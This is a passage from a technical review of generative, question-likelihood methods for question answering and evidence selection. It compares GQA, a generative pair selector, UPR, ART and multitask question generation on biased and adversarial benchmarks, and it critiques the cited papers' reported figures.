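The version without generative training has the same architecture but learns only to rank the 100 candidates. It lost 11.5 points, while the version that learned only to generate lost 3.6. Lewis and Fan infer that generative training establishes relations between question and passage that fine-tuning then calibrates. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that discriminative training is worse in general, because they designed the network to generate questions, and ordinary discriminative networks scored far higher than the ranking-only version's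 72.2.

Letting the decoder copy words from the passage adds 4 points. Lewis and Fan also gave it more to copy by replacing question words with passage words that had the same stem or nearly the same spelling. Both steps help with rare names and misspellings, but they also make it easier for the model to assign a high probability to any question that shares words with the passage. Adversarial sentences exploit this kind of matching.

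The main practical drawback is that answering takes more computation. A conventional model processes the question and passage once, while GQA must run its decoder for each of 250 candidates. Shortening the list to 100 lowers F1 only from 83.7 to 83.1, which seems a good tradeoff. With 50 candidates the score is 81.4, and with 10 it falls to 61.4. The prior selects candidates without using the question, so a short list often omits the right answer. At 250 candidates, the list contains the right answer for more than 98.5% of questions.

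### Training on questions with a built-in shortcut

To test GQA's resistance to artifacts, Lewis and Fan built three biased training sets from SQuAD, one each for questions whose answers are numbers, dates and people. Each training set includes only questions whose passage contains a single item of the answer's type, while passages in the matching validation set contain several. Each set has roughly 1,000 questions.

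A model can therefore answer every training question by choosing an answer of the right type, but on the validation set it would have to guess. It can learn which type to choose without reading the question, because all the answers in a set have the same type.

Lewis and Fan compared GQA with two discriminative models: BiDAF, a recurrent network from 2016, and the network introduced in *QANet* (2018), which uses convolution and attention instead of recurrence. They also included three baselines that ignore the question. These are the F1 scores:

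| Model | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random item of the right type | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| First item of the right type | 35.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GQA's answer prior only | 45.5 | 43.9 | 38.8 |
| BiDAF | 42.1 | 43.8 | 37.3 |
| QANet | 40.6 | 47.8 | 38.6 |
| GQA | 67.6 | 72.5 | 61.9 |

(The random baseline has exactly the same score in all three columns, which looks like a copying error, but nothing important depends on it.)

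GQA leads QANet by 27, 25 and 23 points. With about 1,000 validation questions, the standard error of each score is at most about 1.6 points, so the choice of questions can't explain gaps of this size. BiDAF and QANet did about as well as GQA's prior, which never receives the question. Both models seem to have learned almost nothing from the question, as expected from the saturation argument.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the backward objective, because GQA has other advantages. *QANet* describes a network that starts from fixed vectors for individual words. GQA uses a language model trained on Wikipedia text to produce vectors that depend on the surrounding words, and it has a built-in mechanism for matching question words to passage words. These differences could matter a great deal with only 1,000 training questions. Even on the full SQuAD dataset, a version of BiDAF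 with contextual vectors and an extra attention layer scored 85.6 F1, compared with 77.3 for the original.

Lewis and Fan had a discriminative model with GQA's architecture, the version without generative training, but they report its score only on ordinary SQuAD. Testing it on the biased sets would have provided the missing control, showing how much the pretrained vectors and the architecture contribute by themselves.

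A second useful control would be to train on 1,000 questions without the bias. Theoretical work cited in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* shows that channel models approach their final error rate more rapidly than direct models. GQA might therefore have led on a small unbiased set too, in which case some of its advantage would be due to the small amount of training data.

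Some of the gap would probably survive both controls, since better word vectors don't prevent saturation. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) offers supporting evidence from a neighbouring task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. It reports that a discriminative model got worse as the amount of artificial bias in its training data rose, while a generative one held steady. But Lewis and Fan's table doesn't show whether the backward objective accounts for 20 of the 25 points or for 5.

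### Adversarial SQuAD

Lewis and Fan also tested GQA on the adversarial sentences of Jia and Liang, this time after training on the full SQuAD dataset. It scored 47.3 F1 on AddSent and 57.8 on AddOneSent. They report an improvement of "up to 2.1 F1" over the best previous work, but 2.1 is the margin over QANet. The best earlier results in their table are 46.6 and 56.0, so GQA's lead is 0.7 and 1.8 points. Jia and Liang's test uses 1,000 examples, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

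Jia and Liang measured the scores in that row in 2017 on the Mnemonic Reader, but the table attributes them to a later version, the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader of 2018. The later version, a single discriminative model that also used contextual vectors, scored 58.5 and 67.0, about ten points higher than GQA. *FusionNet* (2017) also reported higher scores than GQA, but for an ensemble, a group of networks that combine their predictions.

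| System | Ordinary F1 | AddSent | AddOneSent | Robustness drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemonic Reader (2017) | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 31.9 and 22.5 |
| QANet | 83.8 | 45.2 | 55.7 | 38.6 and 28.1 |
| GQA | 83.7 | 47.3 | 57.8 | 36.4 and 25.9 |
| FusionNet ensemble | 85.9 | 51.4 | 60.7 | 34.5 and 25.2 |

The drops are approximate because the ordinary scores come from different samples of SQuAD. GQA's drop is a little smaller than QANet's but larger than the older and less accurate Mnemonic Reader's. Changes to a discriminative network provided at least as much protection here as the question likelihood may have provided.

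GQA's advantage was much larger on the biased sets than here, probably in part because saturation is much less complete on the full dataset. Many passages there contain several dates or names, and the type shortcut often fails in training.

The program that writes the adversarial sentences adds one only if it can change at least one word of the question, which should help GQA. But the added sentence also keeps most of the question's other words, while the true evidence may paraphrase them. In the ABC example, the added sentence changes "ABC" and "domestic" and keeps "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution". Suppose that each of the four kept words is three times as likely under the fake answer, and each changed word is ten times as likely under the true one. The kept words then favor the fake answer by a factor of 3⁴ = 81, and the changed words favor the true answer by a factor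 of 10² = 100. These nearly cancel, so the choice depends on the prior. The factor of ten for "ABC" may be too high, since a passage about ABC is likely to contain that name in several places.

GQA did better when the distractors weren't written to resemble the question. In another test, the model had to find the answer in an entire Wikipedia article. Lewis and Fan trained GQA only on single paragraphs, and it scored 78.4 F1. Weaver, a discriminative model, scored 69.7 after the same kind of training and 75.9 after training on whole articles. A model that has learned only to compare spans within one paragraph may produce scores that are hard to compare across paragraphs. Question likelihood is better suited to this comparison because it measures the probability of the same words in every paragraph. GQA still needs to score candidates in each paragraph separately, so the amount of computation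 grows with the length of the article.

### Later work with pretrained models

Nobody appears to have repeated the biased-training experiment with a large pretrained language model. Researchers have used question likelihood with such models for other purposes, and the results are mixed.

*Unsupervised Question Answering by Cloze Translation* (2019) trained a question generator without labelled question–answer pairs and tested two ways of using it. The first was to choose the answer that made the question most likely, and the second was to generate questions for training a conventional answering model. The conventional model did better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing answers by question likelihood. The conventional model could return more kinds of answer, and one version of it started from BERT and so benefited from pretraining.

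In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) ran a control much closer to the one missing from the GQA experiments. They had Google's Gemini-Pro-1.0 write 16 responses to each of 805 varied requests, and used other language models to choose one response per request. GPT-4 then compared each chosen response with one that GPT-4 had written itself. They measured the chosen responses' win rate, adjusted for GPT-4's bias toward long responses.

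An ordinary language model that chose by the likelihood of the request given the response won 29.2% of the time. A model of the same class, trained on the same text, won 24.3% when it chose by the likelihood of the response given the request, about the same as taking a single response without choosing (24.4%). With the type of model held fixed, the direction of scoring therefore made a difference of about 5 points. Choosing by Gemini's own probabilities gave 27.1%. The best result, 32.4%, came from a model that Yerram and colleagues trained from scratch to predict text backwards, from last word to first.

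That is good evidence that question likelihood carries useful information, but it doesn't show less reliance on artifacts. The win rate measures a judge's preference, and none of the requests came with a known shortcut. Free-form responses can also leak the question, because the model that writes the response has read the question and can repeat it. GQA's short spans mostly avoid this problem. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" makes the question about Australia's capital just as easy to regenerate as the correct sentence does.

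Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, applied the method to mathematics. They trained a backward model with 7 billion parameters and used it to choose among 64 solutions from a conventional model. Their score combines both directions, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

log *R* = (1 − λ) log p(*y* | *x*) + λ log p(*x* | *y*)

By Bayes' rule, this equals log p(*y* | *x*) − λ log p(*y*) plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The score penalises answers that are likely regardless of the question. GQA's product of likelihood and prior has no such penalty, and corresponds to λ = 0. The penalty can counteract a model's bias towards common answers, but it can also make the method reject a correct one. Suppose a common answer has a prior of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6 given the question, while a rare answer has a prior of 0.1 and a probability of 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the exponentiated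 scores, ignoring the constant, are 0.6/√0.9 = 0.63 and 0.4/√0.1 = 1.26, so the method picks the rare answer, which is less likely to be right.

Yin and colleagues also prove that the combined score ranks a correct solution above a hallucinated one if the conventional model assigns both about the same likelihood. The proof assumes that the hallucinated solution makes the question harder to reconstruct, and this assumption needs evidence. In one example they give, the conventional model preferred a solution that ignored the need to restart a download, and the backward model gave that solution a low score. A solution that restated the whole problem but contained an arithmetic error would be harder to catch this way.

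The gains were modest on the larger test sets. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.3 points over each model's single most likely solution. The largest gain, from 12.5% to 27.5% on the AMC 2023 competition, was six more problems out of 40, and another model gained nothing on the same test. Each problem required 64 extra passes through the backward model. Yin and colleagues compared their method only with the single most likely solution and with a random choice from the 64 candidate solutions. They did not test choosing among those candidates by the conventional model's own probabilities, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reconstructing the question.

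## Using question likelihood to choose the supporting passages

Dua and colleagues use the question likelihood to choose the passages, whereas GQA uses it to choose a span. Of the three forms of the proposal, their method is the closest to the claim that a model must be able to regenerate the question from good evidence.

### Scoring pairs of passages

Let *C* be the set of passages that come with a question, and *c*ᵢⱼ the pair made up of passages *i* and *j*. The model describes the question and the answer together:

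p(*a*, *q* | *C*) = Σ p(*a* | *q*, *c*ᵢⱼ) p(*q* | *c*ᵢⱼ) p(*c*ᵢⱼ | *C*)

where the sum runs over all pairs. Read from right to left, the factors follow the order in which crowdworkers produced HotpotQA's examples: passages, question, answer. A conventional system replaces the last two factors with p(*c*ᵢⱼ | *q*, *C*), the output of a selector that reads the question along with the passages.

The factor p(*c*ᵢⱼ | *C*) is a prior over pairs of passages. The encoder of T5, a pretrained language model, processes the two passages in each pair as one joined text. A linear layer turns the encoder's vectors for the first and last tokens into a single score, and a softmax converts the scores of all the pairs into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the right pair. The prior doesn't use the question as input, so it can learn only which passages tend to go together.

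The factor p(*q* | *c*ᵢⱼ) comes from T5's decoder, which generates the question from the encoder's vectors for the pair. The encoder isn't given the question either, so its vectors can't leak the question to the decoder. At test time, a separate, larger T5 model answers the question from the pair with the highest product of these two factors. Dua and colleagues also tried summing over all pairs, or keeping several of the best ones, but the gain was too small to justify the extra computation.

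Ten passages form 45 pairs, and the system has to compute the probability of the whole question for each pair. Every passage appears in nine pairs, so the encoder reads it nine times. With 100 passages there would be 4,950 pairs. A conventional selector that compares pairs has just as many to score, so this growth comes from considering passages together, not from generating the question. Dua and colleagues suggest first shortening the list with a method that needs less compute, although the system can't later recover a supporting passage that this method discards. They also warn that their approach may not suit questions that need more than two passages or more than one bridge entity.

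### Training against wrong pairs

The decoder's training uses HotpotQA's labels for the right pair, together with wrong pairs drawn at random from the rest. It maximises

Σₜ log p(*q*ₜ | *q*₍before *t*₎, *c*⁺) + Σₙ Σₜ log [1 − p(*q*ₜ | *q*₍before *t*₎, *c*ₙ)]

where *c*⁺ is the right pair and each *c*ₙ is a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary likelihood of the question. The second, called unlikelihood, penalises the decoder for giving the question's words a high probability when the passages are wrong.

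Of the 44 wrong pairs for a question, 16 contain one of the two supporting passages and 28 contain neither. So a little over a third of the random negatives contain one supporting passage, such as the team's passage combined with a passage about another university. These negatives are harder and more useful than the rest.

The second term also changes what the decoder's probabilities mean. It mostly penalises words that are easy to predict. If the decoder is given a wrong pair and assigns "year" a probability of 0.9 after "founded in what", the penalty is −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats, while a rare name with a probability of 0.05 adds only 0.05 nats. If there are five wrong pairs for each right one and the decoder can't tell them apart, the best probability for "year" is the value of *p* that maximises ln *p* + 5 ln(1 − *p*), which is 1/6, even though the word almost always comes next.

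The decoder can do better only by detecting that the passages don't fit the question and lowering the probability of "year" in response. By then it has processed most of the question and both passages, so it has nearly all the information a conventional selector has. It could learn to act as a selector, making the probabilities of ordinary words depend on whether the passages fit the question. The loss doesn't prevent it from using a shortcut to judge that fit.

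### Results on HotpotQA and WikiHop

Dua and colleagues compared this selector with a standard one, both based on the 220-million-parameter T5. They tested both on HotpotQA's development set and on the version to which Jiang and Bansal had added altered copies of passages.

| Selector | Selection accuracy, ordinary | Selection accuracy, adversarial | Answer F1, ordinary | Answer F1, adversarial |
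|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3 | 91.4 | 79.5 | 76.0 |
| Generative | 97.5 | 96.3 | 81.9 | 80.1 |

The robustness drop in selection accuracy is 3.9 points for the standard selector and 1.2 for the generative one. The drops in answer F1 are 3.5 and 1.8 points. The development set has 7,405 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the gaps in accuracy, but Dua and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

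The generative selector's 4.9-point lead under attack overstates its gain in robustness, because it was already 2.2 points ahead on the ordinary set. The remaining 2.7 points reflect its greater robustness to the altered copies. The attack raised the standard selector's error rate from 4.7% to 8.6% and the generative selector's from 2.5% to 3.7%. These rates are low, which suggests that this attack is no longer very hard for a pretrained model.

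In a separate comparison of passages and sentences, Dua and colleagues list the standard selector's adversarial accuracy as 96.3 instead of the 91.4 in the table above. The 91.4 is almost certainly correct, and the 96.3 looks like a copy of the generative selector's score. A score of 96.3 would mean the standard selector did better under attack than without it, but the text describes a drop of about 4 points. The abstract also gives the generative selector's lead as 4.9 points, which is the difference between 96.3 and 91.4.

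The gain in answers seems to come entirely from better selection, since both systems use the same answering model. That model scores 83.5 F1 when it receives the right pair, so under attack, imperfect selection lowers the standard system's score by 7.5 points and the generative system's by 3.4. The generative system scored 0.3 F1 below Fang and colleagues' published graph-network system on the ordinary set and 1.2 above it on the adversarial set. That comparison is weaker evidence about selection because the answering models also differ.

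On WikiHop the differences are much smaller and could easily be due to chance. Selection accuracy rose from 96.8 to 97.2 and answer F1 from 79.9 to 80.2. WikiHop has no labels for the supporting passages, and Dua and colleagues don't explain how they decided which pair was right. They did not report an adversarial test on WikiHop.

They also sampled questions from the decoder to show that it can combine passages. In one example, one passage is about the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team and the other is about the America East Conference, in which the team plays. The crowdworker had asked what the team's conference was called from 1988 to 1996. One generated question was nearly identical, and another asked for the name from 1979 to 1988. Neither mentioned the America East Conference, so a reader would need both passages to answer. But a third asked which conference the team competes in,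 which the team's passage alone answers. These samples also come from the correct pair of passages, so we can't tell from them how probable the same questions would be given a wrong pair.

### Other explanations for the gain

The prior could account for part of the robustness. HotpotQA's supporting passages come from linked articles and its distractors need not, so a component that compares passages without reading the question could often find the right pair. The prior could also resist some of the attack, because the altered copy about "Dartmouth University" no longer mentions Virginia Commonwealth University and so fits poorly with the passage about the VCU Rams. It would help less when that copy is paired with the extra passage that Jiang and Bansal add to match its new title. The question likelihood should help in that case, because neither passage mentions the team.

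The standard selector also reads both passages and could use the same link between them, but it has no component trained for that purpose alone. Dua and colleagues don't report separate accuracies for the prior and the question likelihood. The system already computes both, so measuring their accuracies would take little extra work and would show how much regenerating the question contributes.

The unlikelihood term is another candidate. The standard selector also has to distinguish right pairs from wrong ones, but the generative system receives a correction at every word of the question, which is a much richer signal than one correction per pair. dos Santos, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond [CLS] through Ranking by Generation*, earlier used the same word-by-word loss to rank single passages, and they did train a version without wrong passages. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks,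 where a question scores 1 if the first right passage is at the top of the list, ½ if it is second, and so on.

| Model and training | YahooQA | WikiQA | WikiPassageQA | InsuranceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, right passages only | 0.768 | 0.555 | 0.738 | 0.516 |
| GPT-2, with unlikelihood | 0.905 | 0.701 | 0.807 | 0.512 |
| GPT-2, with ranking loss | 0.958 | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.494 |
| BART-large, generative, ranking loss | 0.970 | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.529 |
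| BART-large, discriminative, ranking loss | 0.967 | 0.861 | 0.866 | 0.518 |

Training with wrong passages as well as right ones improved results substantially on three of the four datasets. The ranking loss, which requires the question to be more probable given the right passage than given a wrong one by a fixed margin, usually helped even more. dos Santos and colleagues attribute the exception, InsuranceQA, to relevant passages that are wrongly labeled as irrelevant.

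The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of scoring direction. Both systems start from the same pretrained model and use the same kind of loss, but one ranks passages by question likelihood and the other by a learned relevance score. Their results are almost identical on three datasets, and the generative version leads by 0.011 on the fourth. With good negatives, generating the question therefore made little difference on ordinary test sets. The direction could still matter on adversarial passages, which the experiment didn't include.

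Some evidence suggests that negatives are not important. In *A Modern Perspective on Query Likelihood with Deep Generative Retrieval Models*, Lesota, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021) trained five generative rankers on MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries. Their best model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.278 when trained without irrelevant passages, 0.276 when trained with them using a margin loss, and 0.281 using an unlikelihood loss. They conclude that the simplest loss is sufficient.

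Their unlikelihood term may have failed to help because, as they write the formula, it penalises the probability of the entire query and not of each word. A query of several words may have a probability of one in a hundred million even given a relevant passage, and −ln(1 − 10⁻⁸) is practically zero, so the term would hardly affect training. That doesn't explain why the margin loss also failed to help, but the relevance labels in MS MARCO are sparse, and many unlabelled passages may be relevant, as in InsuranceQA. HotpotQA's distractors are more reliably wrong, so the negatives probably did contribute to the results of Dua and colleagues. Training their selector on only the right pairs would show how much.

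### Selecting sentences instead of passages

The advantage of question likelihood disappears when the system selects individual sentences. Dua and colleagues built a discriminative selector that evaluates each sentence against the question, and a generative one that selects a set of sentences and generates the question from them.

| Selector | Ordinary | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, discriminative | 97.6 | 90.9 | 6.7 |
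| Sentences, generative | 90.6 | 89.2 | 1.4 |
| Pairs, generative | 97.5 | 96.3 | 1.2 |
| Pairs, generative, also predicting sentences | 98.1 | 97.2 | 0.9 |

The generative sentence selector loses little accuracy under attack, but it is less accurate than the discriminative one with or without the attack. Comparing only the drops would therefore favor the worse selector. Dua and colleagues attribute its low accuracy to the number of possible sets of sentences, which is far larger than the 45 pairs of passages. Many of these thousands of overlapping sets will also have nearly the same question likelihood, since adding or removing one sentence often changes the probabilities of only a few words.

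In the last row, the pair selector also predicts which sentences in the pair are relevant while it generates the question. This produced the best scores in both conditions, but it uses HotpotQA's sentence labels, which the plain pair selectors don't receive. Without a standard pair selector trained on the same labels, it is unclear whether the extra 0.6 and 0.9 points depend on generating the question at all.

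### Learning evidence without labels

All these selectors learned from labels marking the right evidence. The decoder gave the question a high probability given the right pair because it was trained with labels identifying that pair. The results therefore don't test the stronger claim that having to regenerate the question forces a model to choose informative evidence even without such labels.

The formula itself doesn't require labels. A developer could train all three factors by maximising the sum over pairs, and let the model work out which pairs matter. Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *HOP, UNION, GENERATE*, did this with the forward objective alone. Their system, HUG, first selects a pair of passages, then a set of sentences within each, and generates the answer from those sentences. It treats the selection as unknown and minimises

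−log Σ p(*d* | *q*) p(*z* | *d*, *q*) p(*a* | *q*, *z*)

where *d* is a pair of passages and *z* the selected sentences. The full sum is too large to compute, so for HotpotQA it covers only the ten most probable pairs and the nine most probable sets of sentences for each.

This loss shifts probability towards each candidate in proportion to its share of the sum. Suppose two sets of sentences start out equally probable, and the answer has a probability of 0.8 given the first and 0.2 given the second. Their shares are 80% and 20%, so training favours the first. But if a shortcut gives the answer a probability of 0.8 with either set, the shares are 50% each and training favours neither. Multiplying by the question likelihood would make training favour the first set if the question were more probable given that set.

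HUG, trained with only the answer loss, selected sentences on HotpotQA that scored 72.5 F1 against the human labels. A system trained on those labels scored 87.4, and BM25, a standard formula that ranks text by the words it shares with the question, scored 40.5. HUG's answers scored 73.5, compared with 80.8 for the supervised system. The gap in evidence selection was wider on MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop dataset, where HUG scored 44.4 and the supervised system scored 75.2.

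A correct answer did not reliably show that HUG had found the right evidence. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version that picks each passage independently. On bridge questions, its F1 for selecting passages was 68.6, compared with 87.3 for the full system, but its answers were only 4.1 points worse. One question asks which two rivers meet at the town where Copsi went to live when he became earl of Northumbria. The right passages are about Copsi and York, but the independent version chose those about Copsi and Two Rivers Press, a publisher in Reading. A question generator might not correct this mistake, because the publisher's name makes the words "two rivers" easy to predict, although the passage about York should make "confluence" easier to predict.

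Another of their experiments is closer to the logic of the backward objective. In MultiRC, a dataset of multiple-choice questions, models can often guess the answers without the text. For example, common sense suggests that a judge would describe the law as "not vindictive". Zhao and colleagues trained HUG on this dataset with two kinds of answering model: a classifier that labelled the choices, and a generator that wrote out the choices with a verdict on each. The selected sentences scored 20.0 F1 with the classifier and 48.4 with the generator. (The text of the paper gives the gap as more than 32 points, but these figures differ by 28.4.) On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where guessing is harder, the corresponding scores were 82.0 and 81.5.

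Zhao and colleagues suggest that the generator makes better use of the answers because it must assign a high probability to every word. If so, the saturation argument also applies to evidence without labels, because the longer output still gives the selector something to learn after the verdict has become easy to predict. The support is indirect, however, because the generator was BART and the classifier was RoBERTa, which were pretrained differently, and the text to be explained was the answers, not the question.

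### Ranking passages from a large collection

*Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation* (Sachan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) directly tested question likelihood on unlabelled evidence in search, where a system has to find relevant passages among millions. In its method, UPR, an existing search method first retrieves 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. A pretrained language model receives each passage with the instruction "Please write a question based on this passage", and UPR ranks the passages by the probability the model gives to the actual question. UPR needs no further training. It assumes that all passages are equally probable beforehand, so it has no counterpart to the prior over pairs.

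On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, BM25 placed a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 62.9% of questions. Re-ranking with UPR raised this to 78.6%. Reversing the scoring, to rank by the probability of the passage given the question, did worse than not re-ranking at all, partly because passages are long and contain many words irrelevant to the question. Dos Santos and colleagues give this explanation for a similar result of their own.

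UPR was worse at choosing the single best passage. On the development set, it ranked a passage containing the answer first for 36.1% of questions. The large version of monoT5, a model trained on labelled MS MARCO passages to judge relevance directly, did so for 44.2%, and a version with less than a tenth of UPR's parameters did so for 39.1%. In top-20 accuracy, UPR and the large monoT5 differed by only 1.9 points. One would expect this pattern if ranking by question likelihood favours passages on the right topic whether or not they contain the answer. For example, a passage about the history of the Bowling Hall of Fame can make a question about its location probable without mentioning where it is.

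By 2025, newer methods were being compared with UPR as a baseline. *ASRank* (Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) ranks each passage by how well an answer derived from it matches an "answer scent", a language model's expectation of what the answer should be like. Starting from BM25's results on Natural Questions, it put a passage with the answer first for 47.3% of questions, compared with 35.4% for UPR. Again, the method that used information about the answer was better at the top of the list. For multi-hop questions, *Few-shot Reranking for Multi-hop QA via Language Model Prompting* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2022) scores whole chains of documents by question likelihood. With 128 training examples from HotpotQA, it achieved a recall of 73.6 among the top ten results, compared with 77.8 and 77.5 for two systems trained on thousands of examples.

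UPR leaves its language model unchanged, so it doesn't show how training on question likelihood affects a passage selector. Sachan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Questions Are All You Need to Train a Dense Passage Retriever*, used the same score to train a selector, ART, without any labelled passages. ART retrieves 32 passages for a question, and a fixed language model computes the question's probability given each one. Training then adjusts ART until its passage scores match the language model's. Because the language model is fixed, it can't learn to interpret hidden signals from ART, and because it reads the passages as plain text, the question can't leak to it.

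ART learned to find relevant passages, which is the best evidence here that question likelihood can guide the choice of unlabelled passages. On the development set of Natural Questions, its top 100 passages contained the answer for 87.8% of questions, almost the same as the 88.0% of EMDR², a system trained on questions and answers. But its first passage contained the answer for only 37.6%, against 55.3% for EMDR² and 50.1% for DPR, which learns from labelled passages. Sachan and colleagues think ART trails here because DPR trains on difficult wrong passages and EMDR² uses the answers. ART also depended on its candidate passages. When they replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, the first passage contained the answer for only 6.0% of questions, presumably because nearly all of the random passages were irrelevant and the language model usually had no relevant passage to score above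 the others.

In all these scores, a passage counts as right if it contains the answer's words, even if it mentions them for another reason. Testing a selector on datasets it wasn't trained on comes closest to measuring its reliance on artifacts. After training on Natural Questions, ART found a passage with the answer among its top 20 for 68.0% of questions from SQuAD and 64.3% from EntityQuestions, a set of short questions about named entities. DPR scored 48.9% and 49.7%, while EMDR², which doesn't reconstruct questions, scored 66.8% and 62.7%. BM25 scored highest, with 71.1% and 71.2%. Questions in both datasets share many words with the passages that answer them, so a selector can do well by matching words.

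## Adding question generation as an extra loss on a shared encoder

Scoring every candidate answer by question likelihood takes a lot of compute. When question generation is only an auxiliary loss, developers can discard the generator after training, and the model needs no more compute to run than an ordinary one. Any protection against shortcuts then has to come from the shared encoder's weights.

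### The combined loss and the choices it leaves open

The training loss is

L = L_answer + λ L_question

where L_answer is the forward objective, L_question is the loss for generating the question, and λ is the weight of the second relative to the first. Developers have to decide which parts of the network the two tasks share, what the generator reads, how large λ is and how to mix the tasks during training.

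The fewer weights question answering and question generation share, the less question generation can affect the answers. Wang and colleagues share the whole network and add a binary input that marks the current task, while Tang and colleagues share only the vectors for individual words. *Dual Ask-Answer Network for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2018) describes a design between these two, a single architecture in which the tasks share some parts. *Ask to Understand* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses a shared BERT encoder and a separate output component for each task.

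λ is hard to choose because the two losses differ so much in size. In the earlier example, a shortcut had reduced the answer loss to 0.01 nats, while the question loss for a 12-word question was still 19.3 nats. Even with λ = 0.1, the question contributes 1.93 nats to the total loss, about 190 times as much as the answer. If the developer averages the question loss over its words instead of summing it, the contribution falls to 0.16 nats. Two systems with the same λ can therefore differ twelvefold in how strongly they train on questions.

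A developer can add both losses for the same examples or alternate between batches for each task. With alternating batches, how often each task is sampled also affects its weight. *Subjective Question Answering* (2020), which pairs question answering with a different extra task, compares sampling the two tasks equally with sampling question answering two-thirds of the time. With plain gradient descent, the second scheme gives an average update proportional to that of a joint loss with λ = 0.5. Optimisers such as Adam, which Wang and colleagues used, rescale each step by the size of recent gradients, so the equivalence is only rough.

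The table also includes a system for questions about images, from Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*.

| System | What the tasks share | What the generator reads | Weighting and batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whole network | Document and answer | Alternating batches |
| Tang and colleagues | Word vectors | Answer sentence | Joint, with a penalty for disagreement |
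| Li and colleagues | BERT encoder | Encoder's vectors for question and passages | Joint, λ = 1 |
| Shah and colleagues | Generator uses the answering model's outputs | Predicted answer and attended parts of the image | Joint, λ = 1, with a third loss weighted 0.5 |

### Why the answer can still come from a shortcut

A shortcut remains just as accurate on the training data when question generation is added as an extra loss. A network that answers by shortcut and also generates questions well therefore has a low total loss. The encoder can store the features needed for generation alongside those needed for the shortcut, and the answering component can keep using only the shortcut features.

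The saturation argument is weaker here than for GQA, in which the question's probability determines the answer. Once a shortcut has made the answer easy, the question loss keeps changing the encoder, but the answering component's weights barely change. If a change to the encoder disrupts the shortcut, the answer loss rises and training restores the shortcut.

Some features serve both question generation and shortcuts. A generator has to detect that the answer is a date before it can begin a question with "When", and the type shortcut requires the same information. The generator also has to predict which passage words to copy into the question, which can support word matching.

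An extra loss could still help by changing what the network learns first. If generating questions teaches the encoder how facts in a passage are connected, the answering component may use those connections before it learns a shortcut. Only experiments can show whether this happens, because it depends on the data and the network.

In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained a network with a shared encoder to answer questions, pick the supporting sentences and predict relations between entities, such as that Philip III of France was the father of Charles of Valois. They then tested it on altered questions, some of which asked directly for one of these relations. The network predicted the relations correctly for 6,450 questions but answered only 2,420 (37.5%) of those correctly. Some of the altered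 questions were comparisons, which require a further step, so the relations alone would not always have been enough. Even so, when answering, the network often failed to use relations it had predicted correctly.

### Alternating between answering and asking

Wang and colleagues' network receives a document and a condition. For question answering, the condition is the question and the target is the answer. For question generation, the condition is the answer and the target is the question. The network encodes the document separately from the condition, so the question can't leak to the generator. At each step of generating a question, the decoder either copies a word from the document or picks one of the 100 most frequent question words, so it has to copy nearly every name and topic word. When the network produces an answer, the decoder can only copy.

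They trained on SQuAD and tested on its official development set.

| Model | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Answering only | 54.5 | 41.0 |
| Answering and asking | 63.8 | 51.7 |
| Match-LSTM, word-by-word version | 68.2 | 54.4 |

The reported gain of "about 10%" is 9.3 points in F1 and 10.7 in exact match. This is large, but the baseline is weak. Match-LSTM, a 2016 network that only answers questions, scores 13.7 F1 points above the baseline and 4.4 above the joint model. Wang and colleagues chose the version of Match-LSTM that, like their own model, builds an answer one word at a time. Another Match-LSTM, which they trained to judge the generated questions, scored 73.8 F1 on the same data.

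A weak baseline leaves more room for improvements that have nothing to do with understanding the question. Joint training uses every example twice, once to generate the answer and once to generate the question, and the questions give the decoder much more practice at copying from the document than the short answers do. Wang and colleagues didn't try another task that would provide the same practice, such as reproducing a sentence from the document. They found that joint training improved every type of answer and tended to help most where the baseline was weakest, which would fit either a better understanding of the question or more practice at copying.

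Their two examples suggest how learning to generate questions could also harm answering. In the first, the document states that Eisenhower endorsed his vice president, Richard Nixon, against John F. Kennedy. When asked whom Eisenhower endorsed, the answering-only model chose Kennedy and the joint model chose Nixon. The question the joint model generated for this passage was about the vice president, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this drew its attention to the right name. In the second example, the question was why Tesla went to Karlovac. The answering-only model correctly answered that he went to attend school, but the joint model answered that a maths teacher had influenced him. The question it generated was what Tesla did at the school. If their explanation is right, joint training can shift answers towards the question the model would generate instead of the one the user asked.

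All these scores are for ordinary SQuAD questions, so they don't measure reliance on artifacts.

### Penalising disagreement between the two directions

Tang and colleagues train separate models to choose the sentence that answers a question and to generate a question from a sentence. They connect the models through an identity. The joint probability of a question and an answer can be factored in two ways:

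p(*a*) p(*q* | *a*) = p(*q*) p(*a* | *q*)

Two models trained separately will usually violate it, so each training loss includes a penalty for the size of the violation:

L_dual = [log p(*a*) + log p(*q* | *a*) − log p(*q*) − log p(*a* | *q*)]²

The generator supplies p(*q* | *a*), and the answering model supplies p(*a* | *q*). Simple language models that predict each word from the previous one supply p(*a*) and p(*q*).

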